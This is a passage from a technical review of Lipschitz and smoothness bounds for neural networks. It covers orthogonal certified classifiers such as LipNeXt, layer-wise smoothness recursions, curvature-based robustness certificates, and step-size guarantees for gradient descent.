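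Exact exponentials of large matrices are slow to compute, but large models train with small steps, for which a few terms of the series are enough. When the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, LipNeXt keeps I + A + A²/2, which stretches lengths by at most one part in five million. It adds terms for larger steps and computes the full exponential once the norm reaches 1. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Small errors still build up, so after each pass through the training data the optimizer replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Every few steps it also goes back to an earlier W and moves it only half as far along the recent updates. Leaving out either measure reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by about a percentage point.

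Each block of the network treats the image as a grid of positions, each with a list of channel values, and works as follows:

1. It adds a learned number to each position, which tells later layers where in the image they are.
2. It multiplies every channel list by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts a sixteenth of the channels one position up, another sixteenth down, and two more to the left and right, with wrap-around.
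4. It multiplies by Rᵀ and a second orthogonal matrix M, then adds a bias.
5. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

A shift with wrap-around only reorders values, so it preserves length. It is also the only operation that moves information across the image, by one position per block. Removing it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting all the channels lowered it to 79.0%. The network uses shifts instead of attention, which has no simple Lipschitz bound.

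LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. On eight processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a model with 1 billion weights. BRONet, a 2025 network that makes its convolutions orthogonal at each frequency, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million weights. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains in 16-bit arithmetic, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need higher precision. Brau and colleagues warn that the guarantee then depends on rounding throughout the training program. If each of 32 blocks stretched lengths by 0.1%, for example, the true constant could be 1.03, and the certified radii would be about 3% too large.

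Three other papers from 2026 relax the constraint. *Infeasible Momentum Orthogonalized Methods for Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* develops "landing" methods, which save time by letting the weights drift away from orthogonality and gradually pulling them back. The final weights may not be exactly orthogonal, so a certificate would need a final correction or a measured norm. *ManifoldFlow* learns the singular values within fixed limits and reports its largest gains in language modelling with recurrent networks. Unequal singular values can bring back the misalignment that makes the product bound loose. *LiST* keeps the singular values equal but changes their common value during training. It divides a total bound evenly among the 18 layers of its network, so a total of 10 gives each layer a constant of 10^(1/18), or about 1.14.

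### Certified accuracy

Making a network 1-Lipschitz guarantees a certified radius, but that radius may be tiny unless training also widens the margins. Certifying the common Euclidean test radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20, and a radius of 1 requires 1.41. Designers therefore use losses that penalise images whose margins are too small. LipNeXt trains for radii up to 1.5 times the test radius.

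Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10. In the table, Cayley is Trockman and Kolter's network. AOL (2022) rescales each matrix so that its norm is at most 1. LiResNet (2023) estimates layer norms by power iteration and penalises their product. The networks in the last two rows were also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
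|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 68 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

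At about the same size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 0.6 to 3.4 points higher than BRONet's, so the design helps even without more weights. Among the networks trained without extra images, AOL had the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower.

ImageNet is much harder because it has 1,000 classes and larger images. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which introduced LiResNet, reported the first certificates for ImageNet that do not rely on random sampling. The next table gives Hu and colleagues' comparison. They trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so each certified figure comes from a different model with its own accuracy.

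| Network | Weights | Accuracy, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | not given | not given |
| BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not given | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
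| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The largest LipNeXt leads clearly at radius 1. At radius 36/255, it is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with extra images, although it has 23 times as many weights.

### The cost in accuracy, and what size buys

The main objection to these networks is that they lose too much accuracy on ordinary images. Unconstrained classifiers have long exceeded 80% on ImageNet, while the largest LipNeXt reaches 57.0%. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the best LipNeXt reaches 92.7% and the ordinary network in Cisse and colleagues' tests reached 95.6%.

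The constraint on ℓ cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy, because dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. Accuracy falls because training also requires wide margins, and because the available 1-Lipschitz designs may be harder to train than ordinary ones. The margin requirement clearly lowers accuracy, since the same LipNeXt design with 2 billion weights loses 16 points when trained for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255.

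Hu and colleagues reply that much of the loss comes from networks being too small. Earlier certified networks stopped improving as they grew, but LipNeXt did not. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, with 32 blocks, going from 1,024 channels to 2,048 and then 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2% and 30.0%. Ordinary accuracy rose with it, from 40.5% to 45.8% and 51.7%. Each doubling of the channels quadruples the number of weights, so each gain of three or four points in certified accuracy took four times as many weights. Adding depth helped less. At 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.9% with 64, then stayed level with 128 blocks.

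Larger networks also need more training data. Without extra images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million weights on CIFAR-10 reduced certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, because the larger network overfitted its training images. Adding generated images solved this, but Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about five points of certified accuracy.

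The certified radii are also small. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 36/255 spread evenly over all the values moves each by less than a tenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. A change of length 1 moves each by about two thirds of a step. If the whole change falls on a single colour value of one pixel, that value can move by 36 steps at the smaller radius and by the full 255 at the larger.

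*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading approaches for Euclidean perturbations. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and requires running the classifier thousands of times per image instead of once.

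## 2020: smoothness constants for layers that multiply weights and inputs

All the weights change together during training, so a layer can't be treated as a linear map. It multiplies its own weights by a signal that depends on the weights of every earlier layer. In 2020, Roulet and Harchaoui bounded the Lipschitz constant ℓ and the smoothness constant L of a network's output as a function of all its weights. They started with a single multiplication, added the activation function, and then worked through the network layer by layer.

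### Why a multiplication has a finite L but no ℓ

A bilinear map β combines an input x with a list of weights u. Each output is a sum of products of one entry of x and one entry of u, with fixed coefficients:

β(x, u)ₖ = Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼₖ xᵢ uⱼ.

The three-way array of coefficients, B, is called a tensor. Its norm ‖B‖ is the greatest length β(x, u) can have when x and u have length 1, so ‖β(x, u)‖ ≤ ‖B‖‖x‖‖u‖ for all x and u.

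If x changes by a and u changes by b, the output changes by

β(a, u) + β(x, b) + β(a, b).

For tiny changes a and b, the last term, β(a, b), is negligible, so the derivative at (x, u) is the map that turns (a, b) into β(a, u) + β(x, b). Doubling x and u doubles this derivative, so its size has no upper limit and no Lipschitz constant ℓ holds for all x and u.

The derivative does change at a limited rate. Between the points (x, u) and (x′, u′) it changes by

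β(a, u − u′) + β(x − x′, b),

whose length is at most ‖B‖(‖a‖‖u − u′‖ + ‖x − x′‖‖b‖). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by a product of lengths, this is at most ‖B‖ times the length of (a, b) times the distance between the two points. Therefore L ≤ ‖B‖. If x = x′ and b = 0, only β(a, u − u′) remains, and the right choice of a and u − u′ makes it as long as the bound allows, so L equals ‖B‖.

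### Dense and convolutional layers

In a dense (fully connected) layer, the bilinear map is the product Wx. The length of its list of weights is the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, which is at least the spectral norm, so

‖Wx‖ ≤ ‖W‖_F ‖x‖.

The length of the output can equal the product of the lengths of W and the input. For example, if W is the single row (0.6, 0.8) and the input is also (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1 and the output is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. So L = 1 for dense layers of any size. Adding a bias doesn't change L, because the bias term is linear and has no curvature.

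For a convolution with one k×k filter w and stride s, output p is wᵀΠₚx, where Πₚ picks out the p-th patch of the image. This is at most ‖w‖ times the length of the patch. Adding the squares over all patches gives

‖β(x, w)‖² ≤ ‖w‖² Σₚ ‖Πₚx‖² ≤ ⌈k/s⌉² ‖w‖² ‖x‖².

The second step counts how many patches contain each value of the image. A value lies in at most ⌈k/s⌉ patch positions horizontally and ⌈k/s⌉ vertically, so its square appears at most ⌈k/s⌉² times in the sum. This gives L ≤ ⌈k/s⌉. With several filters, the squared outputs and the squared weights both add up, so the constant doesn't change.

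For a 3×3 filter at stride 1, the constant is 3. The constant is also 3 for AlexNet's first layer, which has 11×11 filters at stride 4, and it is 5 for the second layer, which has 5×5 filters at stride 1. If the patches don't overlap, the constant is 1. The value 3 is exact for a 3×3 filter on an image that wraps around, because a filter with nine weights of 1/3 has length 1 and turns an image of ones into an image of threes.

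A convolution has a larger L than a dense layer because each weight affects the output at many positions. Treating the convolution as a dense layer would give a much looser bound. On a 32-by-32 image with wrap-around, the written-out matrix repeats every weight 1,024 times, so its Frobenius norm is 32 times the filter's Euclidean norm. Counting patches gives a factor of 3 instead.

### Limits on weights and inputs bring back ℓ

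A layer that computes Wx has a Lipschitz constant in W and x together if W has Frobenius norm at most R and x has length at most m. When W changes by A and x by a, the product changes by Ax + Wa to first order. The length of this change is at most m‖A‖_F + R‖a‖, which is at most √(m² + R²) times the length of (A, a). With R = 2 and m = 1, the Lipschitz bound is √5, about 2.24. For a convolution with kernel size k and stride s, the bound is ⌈k/s⌉ times larger.

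The same idea works for any function with a finite L. Within distance r of a starting point, the norm of the derivative can grow by at most rL, so ℓ in that region is at most the norm at the starting point plus rL.

The user can choose R, but the limit m is harder to set. For the first layer, m is the length of the training example. Each later layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the bound on its input depends on all the earlier layers.

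### How L combines under composition

When one function follows another, their ℓ values multiply. The rule for L has two terms. If g comes first and f second, the derivative of f(g(x)) is f′(g(x)) g′(x), and its change between two inputs x and y splits into

[f′(g(x)) − f′(g(y))] g′(x) + f′(g(y)) [g′(x) − g′(y)].

In the first part, f′ changes by at most L_f times the distance between g(x) and g(y). That distance is at most ℓ_g‖x − y‖, and the remaining factor g′(x) contributes another ℓ_g. In the second part, f′ has norm at most ℓ_f and g′ changes by at most L_g‖x − y‖. Together they give

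L(f∘g) ≤ L_f ℓ_g² + ℓ_f L_g.

Because ℓ_g is squared, the position of a large slope in a network affects L. The functions sin(10x) and 10 sin(x) both have ℓ = 10. The first multiplies by 10 before the sine and has L = 100, while the second multiplies afterwards and has L = 10.

For a chain of k functions, numbered from the input, repeated use of the rule gives

L ≤ Σⱼ Lⱼ (ℓ₁⋯ℓⱼ₋₁)² (ℓⱼ₊₁⋯ℓₖ).

The bound on a composition's smoothness constant is a sum with one term per function. Each term is that function's smoothness constant L, multiplied by the squares of the earlier functions' Lipschitz constants ℓ and by the later functions' Lipschitz constants. If ten functions each have ℓ = 2 and L = 1, their composition has ℓ ≤ 1,024 and L ≤ 523,776. If each has ℓ = 1 and L = 1, the bound on the composition's L is only 10.

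Like the product bound, this rule ignores cancellation. On the interval from 0 to 1, log(eˣ) equals x, so its smoothness constant is 0, but the rule gives an upper bound of e² + e, or about 10.1.

The activation function needs a finite L too, which rules out ReLU but not softplus. For the sigmoid, Roulet and Harchaoui give an L of 1/10, slightly above the exact 0.096. GELU's L is about 0.80, because its second derivative, (2 − x²)φ(x), is largest at zero. The function log(1 + e^(βx))/β approaches ReLU as β grows, but its L, β/4, grows too.

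### The recursion for a whole network

Roulet and Harchaoui's algorithm applies these rules from the first layer to the last. At layer t it computes mₜ, a bound on the length of the layer's output, and then ℓₜ and Lₜ, which bound the two constants of that output as a function of all the weights so far. Write c for the L of the layer's multiplication (1 for dense layers, ⌈k/s⌉ for convolutions), R for the limit on the length of its weights, and ℓ_a and L_a for the constants of the activation a. Without biases, the updates are

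mₜ = ℓ_a c R mₜ₋₁ + ‖a(0)‖,

ℓₜ = ℓ_a (c R ℓₜ₋₁ + c mₜ₋₁),

Lₜ = ℓ_a (c R Lₜ₋₁ + 2c ℓₜ₋₁) + L_a (c R ℓₜ₋₁ + c mₜ₋₁)².

The bounds start with m₀ equal to the length of the example. Since the example does not depend on the weights, ℓ₀ = L₀ = 0.

In the second line, changing the earlier weights changes the layer's input, and the layer multiplies that change by at most cR. Changing the layer's own weights changes the result by at most c times the size of the input. In the third line, cRLₜ₋₁ is the contribution from the curvature of the earlier layers. The term 2cℓₜ₋₁ arises because the layer multiplies its own weights by an input that depends on earlier weights, and the second derivative counts each pair of own and earlier weights twice. The last term is the curvature of the activation times the squared slope from the composition rule.

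The paper's size update differs from the first line above. It bounds the product of weights and input by adding one term for the weights and one for the input, each equal to cRmₜ₋₁, so it counts the bilinear term twice. The bound is still valid, but mₜ can be twice as large as necessary after one layer and 1,024 times as large after ten. The excess carries over into ℓ and L, which both depend on m.

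### A chain of single weights

The smallest deep network has one weight per layer, no activation and an input of 1. With τ layers, its output is the product w₁w₂⋯w_τ. If every weight lies between −R and R, the recursion gives mₜ = Rᵗ and

ℓ = τ R^(τ−1), L = τ(τ−1) R^(τ−2).

For R = 2, the first three layers give ℓ = 1, 4, 12 and L = 0, 2, 12.

The exact constants are easy to find here. Each entry of the gradient is the product of the other τ − 1 weights, so it is at most R^(τ−1), and the gradient's length is at most √τ R^(τ−1). The matrix of second derivatives has zeros on its diagonal, and every other entry is a product of τ − 2 weights. Its norm is largest when every weight equals R. The curvature is then strongest when all the weights increase together, and it equals (τ−1)R^(τ−2). The table compares the values for ten layers and R = 2.

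| Calculation | ℓ | L |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion with the published size update | 523,776 | 518,656 |
| Recursion with the bilinear term counted once | 5,120 | 23,040 |
| Exact | 1,619 | 2,304 |

Even with the size corrected, L is ten times too large. The recursion adds up the worst effect of changing the earlier weights and the worst effect of changing the current one, as if each change could have length 1. But a change of length 1 in the whole list of weights has to be shared between them. If it puts a length p into the earlier weights and q into the current one, then p² + q² = 1. Using this at every layer replaces the two updates by

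ℓₜ = √(R²ℓₜ₋₁² + mₜ₋₁²),

Lₜ = ½ (R Lₜ₋₁ + √(R²Lₜ₋₁² + 4ℓₜ₋₁²)).

These give the exact constants for the chain of single weights at any depth and any R. For dense layers without activations, they give only upper bounds.

The chain also shows why deep networks have no global L. With two weights, L = 1 for every R, as for any single product. With three or more, L grows with R, so L, like ℓ, is bounded only when the weights are.

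Training minimises a loss h of the network's output, and the composition rule gives L ≤ ℓ_h L_τ + L_h ℓ_τ² for the loss and network combined. If the loss is half the squared output, then on the ten-layer chain with R = 2 the output is at most 1,024, so ℓ_h = 1,024 and L_h = 1. The bound is about 49.8 million, while the exact value is about 4.98 million. A step size based on the bound would therefore be about ten times smaller than necessary.

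The bound is even looser for wide layers, because R limits the Frobenius norm, while the most a layer can stretch its input is given by the spectral norm. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of random, normally distributed weights with spectral norm 1 has a Frobenius norm of about 16. After ten such layers, the recursion's bound on the signal is about 10¹² times the length of the input, although the signal cannot grow. Later work therefore measures each layer's weights in the spectral norm.

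### VGG and batch normalisation

Roulet and Harchaoui applied their algorithm to VGG, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and three dense layers. They limited the weights of every layer to length 1, set the input's length to 1 and used batches of 128 images. All the filters are 3×3 with stride 1, so each convolution has a constant of 3. For one image and no biases, the recursion with the corrected size gives ℓ ≤ 16 × 3¹³, or about 25.5 million, for the scores as a function of the weights.

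ReLU and max pooling have no finite L, so the original VGG has no bound on L. Roulet and Harchaoui replaced them with softplus and average pooling and found that the estimate of ℓ changed by at most one part in 10,000. This is hard to reconcile with their own recursion. Softplus maps zero to log 2, about 0.69, and VGG's first layer has 3.2 million outputs per image, so the offset ‖a(0)‖ is about 1,240. With an input of norm 1, that offset should raise the estimate by a factor in the hundreds. Subtracting log 2 from softplus removes the offset without changing ℓ or L.

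They also used a constant of 1 for average pooling, instead of the exact 1/2 for VGG's 2×2 windows. With a centred softplus and no biases, using 1/2 for all five pooling layers would make the estimate for the smoothed network 32 times smaller.

The second experiment added batch normalisation after each convolution. During training, this operation takes each feature's mean and variance σ² from the current batch, so it is not linear as it is after training. It divides by √(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Roulet and Harchaoui bound its constants by

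ℓ ≤ 2/√ε, L ≤ 2/(ε√n)

for a batch of n images. In the appendix, the bound on L has an extra factor, the number of features. It isn't needed, because batch normalisation treats each feature separately and the largest single constant is enough. The factor 2 in ℓ isn't needed either. The slope is steepest, at 1/√ε, when a feature has the same value for the whole batch.

Batch normalisation raised the estimates of the network's ℓ and L when ε = 0.01 and lowered both when ε = 100. Normalisation caps the size of each layer's output, which stops m from growing through the network, but it also multiplies slopes by up to 1/√ε, which is 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

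Roulet and Harchaoui present this as a way to identify the benefits of batch normalisation, but the evidence is weak. At ε = 100, a feature with variance 1 shrinks by a factor of about 10, and shrinking the weights would also lower the bounds. The widely used PyTorch library sets ε to 0.00001 by default, which gives a slope of up to 316 per layer. The bound is then far worse with batch normalisation than without it, although batch normalisation usually makes training easier. The steepest slope rarely matters in practice because few features are nearly constant over a batch.

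### Certificates from curvature

The same composition rule applies when the weights are fixed and the input changes. Multiplying by the weights is then linear, so all the curvature comes from the activations. A bound on the smoothness constant L with respect to the input can give a larger certified radius than a bound on the Lipschitz constant ℓ.

Let f be the margin of the correct class over one rival, and let g be the length of its gradient at the image. One backward pass through the network gives g exactly. If the gradient of f has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length r leaves a margin of at least

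f − g r − L r²/2.

This stays positive as long as r is below

(√(g² + 2Lf) − g) / L.

Suppose the margin is 1, the slope at the image is 0.5 and L = 1. The curvature certificate then gives a radius of √2.25 − 0.5 = 1. If the steepest slope anywhere is 2, the Lipschitz certificate uses that slope everywhere and gives a radius of only 0.5. In this example, the curvature certificate gives a larger radius whenever L is below 6. With L = 100, its radius falls to 0.14.

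Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, introduced certificates of this kind. They search for the point closest to the image x₀ at which the margin is zero, by minimising

½‖x − x₀‖² + η f(x)

for different values of η. The margin can curve up or down, but its curvature is at most L. When η lies between −1/L and 1/L, the first term therefore curves upward strongly enough to make the sum convex, and a numerical search can find its minimum reliably. Each such η gives a proved lower bound on the distance. If the minimum for the best η lies exactly where the margin is zero, that point is the nearest adversarial example and the certificate can't be improved. *Fantastic Four* (2019), a paper on the norms of convolutions, derives the same certificate in an appendix.

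For deep networks, Singla and Feizi bound L by a sum over the hidden layers. Each term contains the square of the product of the earlier layers' norms, as in the chain formula above. The bound therefore loosens quickly as depth grows, and it gives poor certificates unless training keeps the curvature low. Singla and Feizi do this with a penalty, a small extra term in the training loss that grows with the curvature bound. The table compares their average certified radius with that of CROWN, an earlier method that uses bounds on slopes, for sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST digits.

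| Network | Training | Accuracy | CROWN | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | ordinary | 98.4% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 2 layers | with penalty | 98.1% | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 4 layers | ordinary | 98.4% | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 4 layers | with penalty | 97.4% | 0.41 | 1.05 |

The penalty raised the average radius of the four-layer network more than 200-fold and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. With a stronger penalty, the method found the provably nearest adversarial example for 44% of the test images on a two-layer network and 20% on a four-layer one. Without any penalty, those figures were 2% and 0.01%.

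At a radius of 1.58, Singla and Feizi reached certified accuracies of 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% for networks with two, three and four layers. The best competing method, which tracks the range of values each unit can take, stayed just below 45% at every depth. By default, Singla and Feizi certified each image only against the class with the second-highest score, so in these results another class could still overtake the predicted one within the certified radius.

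Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, turned the method into a recursion over layers that also covers convolutions, residual blocks and networks with many outputs. They gave the closed formula for the certified radius above and applied the composition rule directly to the Lipschitz constant of the derivative, so the second derivative doesn't have to exist everywhere. The method therefore allows the ELU activation, which equals x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for negative ones. Its slope is continuous, but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero.

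Their bounds are also tighter. They use a better estimate than the product of norms for the slopes of the earlier layers. They also fix one of the two points in the definition of the Lipschitz constant at the image being certified, since a certificate only compares other inputs with that image. For example, the hyperbolic tangent has Lipschitz constant ℓ = 1, but no line from its point at x = 2 to another point on its graph is steeper than 0.582.

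On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Entesari and colleagues compared training with a curvature penalty to two methods based on ℓ: CRM (2023), which trains for large Lipschitz-based radii, and SLL (2022), a design for 1-Lipschitz residual layers.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dense layers | CRM | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
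| 6 dense layers | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| 1-Lipschitz, convolutional | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| 1-Lipschitz, convolutional | SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The curvature penalty gave higher accuracy and much higher certified accuracy on the dense network. On the 1-Lipschitz network, the gain was smaller and ordinary accuracy fell by four points. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the curvature bound is the sum of the layers' L values, so it grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially.

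These networks have at most 4 million weights, and their certified accuracy is well below that of the much larger LipNeXt. The curvature method can't simply be added to LipNeXt, because LipNeXt's activation is the absolute value, which has a corner at zero and therefore no finite smoothness constant L.

A bound on L can also prove that an attack exists. Moving the image a distance r against the margin's gradient leaves a margin of at most f − g r + L r²/2. With f = 1, g = 2 and L = 1, this bound reaches zero at r = 0.59 and the certified radius is 0.45, so the nearest adversarial example is between 0.45 and 0.59 away. For one CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% accuracy, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of images at radius 36/255 and proved that attacks exist within that radius for a further 6.45%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 47.16% and 49.74%. An ordinary numerical attack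 reduced accuracy to 48.46%, which is a tighter upper limit than the one from curvature.

### Software, and bounds without a limit on the weights

Programs can run all these recursions automatically, because the calculation for each layer uses only a few numbers from the previous one. Scaman and Virmaux released AutoLip in 2018 as an add-on to PyTorch, but it computes only ℓ. Entesari and colleagues published code for L with respect to the input.

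Such programs can easily contain subtle mistakes, as the doubled size term in Roulet and Harchaoui's algorithm shows. That mistake only made the bound larger, but one that made the bound too small would make a guarantee false. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program formally proved correct. It computes upper bounds on ℓ, but not on L, once for each network and then checks each output against them. While building it, the researchers found errors in the design and code of earlier certifiers that could invalidate their guarantees.

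Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, remove the need to choose R in advance. They prove that between any two settings of a network's weights, the gradient changes by at most the distance between the settings times a polynomial in the weight norms at both. For τ layers, the polynomial has degree 2τ − 2. They require activations with a finite ℓ and L, which excludes ReLU, and they treat networks with one output.

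For the chain of single weights, L grows with the same power of R. When the loss is half the squared output, L is exactly (2τ − 1)R^(2τ−2), which gives the 4.98 million found above for ten layers and R = 2. A curved activation produces this power even before the loss is applied, because the last term of Lₜ squares a slope that already grows like R^(τ−1).

Mu and Klabjan credit a 2026 paper by Wang with first observing that a polynomial in the weights bounds how much the gradient can change. Roulet and Harchaoui's recursion already implies such a bound for smooth activations. For any two settings of the weights, R can be set for each layer to the larger of that layer's two weight norms. Both settings then lie inside the allowed region, and every update in the recursion is a polynomial in R. Mu and Klabjan state the dependence explicitly and use it to prove that gradient descent converges even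 if the weights grow without limit.

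## 2019 onward: what smoothness promises about convergence, and how training departs from it

Gradient descent on a training loss F repeats the update w ← w − η∇F(w), where w lists all the weights and η is the step size. A finite smoothness constant L for F gives a step size at which gradient descent is certain to make progress.

### The descent inequality

Suppose the weights move from w to w + v in a straight line. At the start, F changes along this line at the rate ∇F(w)·v. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient has changed by at most Lt‖v‖, so the rate has changed by at most Lt‖v‖². Adding up the rates from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

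F(w + v) ≤ F(w) + ∇F(w)·v + (L/2)‖v‖².

For a gradient step, v = −η∇F(w), and the inequality becomes

F(w − η∇F(w)) ≤ F(w) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇F(w)‖².

The loss therefore falls whenever η is below 2/L and the gradient is not zero. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2L).

As long as the gradient is longer than some target ε, each step of size 1/L lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2L). The total fall cannot exceed F₀ − F*, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Gradient descent thus reaches a gradient of length ε or less within

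2L(F₀ − F*)/ε²

steps. With L = 100, a gap of 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 40,000 steps. Halving ε quadruples the number.

In practice, training usually estimates the gradient at each step from a small batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Roulet and Harchaoui state that if the estimate's error has variance σ², steps of size 1/(2L) reach a gradient of length about ε + σ in a number of steps of the same order as with exact gradients. With this step size, the guaranteed gradient length therefore can't fall below about σ.

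A small gradient means the loss is nearly flat at that point, but the model may still perform badly. Guaranteeing that training reaches the lowest loss requires a further condition, such as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, ‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − F*) for some μ > 0. Each step of size 1/L then multiplies the gap to F* by at most 1 − μ/L. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, cite work showing that networks with enough weights satisfy the condition, at least near their starting weights. This guarantee covers only the loss on the training examples.

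### A loss on top of a network

The training loss is a composition F(w) = h(ψ(w)), where ψ gives the network's outputs as a function of its weights and h measures their error. The composition rule gives

L_F ≤ L_ψ·ℓ_h + ℓ_ψ²·L_h.

The standard classification loss contributes only small factors, ℓ_h = √2 and L_h = 1/2, but the network's contribution can be enormous. For VGG with every layer's weights limited to length 1, the earlier bound on ℓ_ψ was 25.5 million, which makes the second term alone about 3 × 10¹⁴. The guaranteed step size is then below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. From a starting loss of 6.9, which corresponds to random guessing among 1,000 classes, the bound on the number of steps needed to reach a gradient of length 0.1 is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

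Both ℓ_ψ and L_ψ are generally finite only on a bounded set of weights, so Roulet and Harchaoui's algorithm keeps the weights inside such a set. Squared error also requires this limit, because its slope grows with the output. The algorithm is therefore guaranteed only to end at a point where no small move within the set lowers the loss much, though a move out of the set might.

### Two weights and no global L

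The function

F(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

is the squared error of a two-layer network with one weight per layer, an input of 1 and a target of 1. Its gradient is (ab − 1)·(b, a), and its matrix of second derivatives has b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 elsewhere. The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. At those points the matrix has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b², so the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) is a² + b².

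In the sharpest direction near a minimum, the loss resembles the parabola ½Sx², where S is the sharpness and x is the distance from the minimum. A gradient step with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. The distance shrinks only if ηS is below 2, so the step size must be below 2/S for stability.

| Minimum (a, b) | Sharpness | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.47 |
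| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.02 |
| (100, 0.01) | 10,000 | 0.0002 |

All four networks compute the same function and differ only in how the product is split between the layers. The sharpness can be arbitrarily large, so no global L exists. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent converges from points near (1, 1). Starting from (10, 0.11), it diverges, and the product ab takes the successive values 1.1, 0.1, 9.1, −67 and −2,179.

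If both weights must stay between −10 and 10, the loss-on-network rule gives a bound on L_F. The product ab has L_ψ = 1 and ℓ_ψ² = 200, while the squared error has L_h = 1 and a slope of at most 101, so L_F ≤ 101 + 200 = 301. The curvature reaches 301 at (10, −10), so L_F is exactly 301. The guaranteed step of 1/301 is about 300 times shorter than the largest stable step at (1, 1). Limiting the weights to between −0.5 and 0.5 lowers L_F to 1.75, but then ab cannot exceed 0.25 and the loss cannot fall below 0.28.

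This function's gradient is also zero at (0, 0), which is a bad model with loss ½. Gradient descent with small steps from (1, −1) converges to that point because the two weights always remain opposite in sign and equal in size. The PL condition holds with μ equal to the smallest value of a² + b² in the region, so it fails in any region that contains the origin.

### Curvature that grows with the gradient

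Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, measured how much L varies during training. At each recorded step, they compared the gradient at the old weights with the gradient at several points on the way to the new weights, and took the largest change per unit of distance. This gives a lower bound on the maximum curvature in that region, and covers only the direction the optimizer moved in.

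Zhang and colleagues mainly tested a recurrent language model with three layers of 1,150 units, trained on 887,000 words. The measured smoothness constant varied greatly and rose with the length of the gradient. A 20-layer residual network classifying CIFAR-10 photographs showed no such correlation under its default training, but it did when they used a large step size and clipped long gradients. They suggest that clipping lets training pass safely through sharply curved regions, which an unclipped run can avoid only by taking small steps.

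They proposed replacing the fixed constant L with a bound that depends on the gradient:

‖∇²F(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇F(w)‖.

A function that satisfies this inequality is called (L₀, L₁)-smooth. The exponential function eˣ has no finite smoothness constant L, but it equals its own first and second derivatives, so it satisfies the inequality with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 1.

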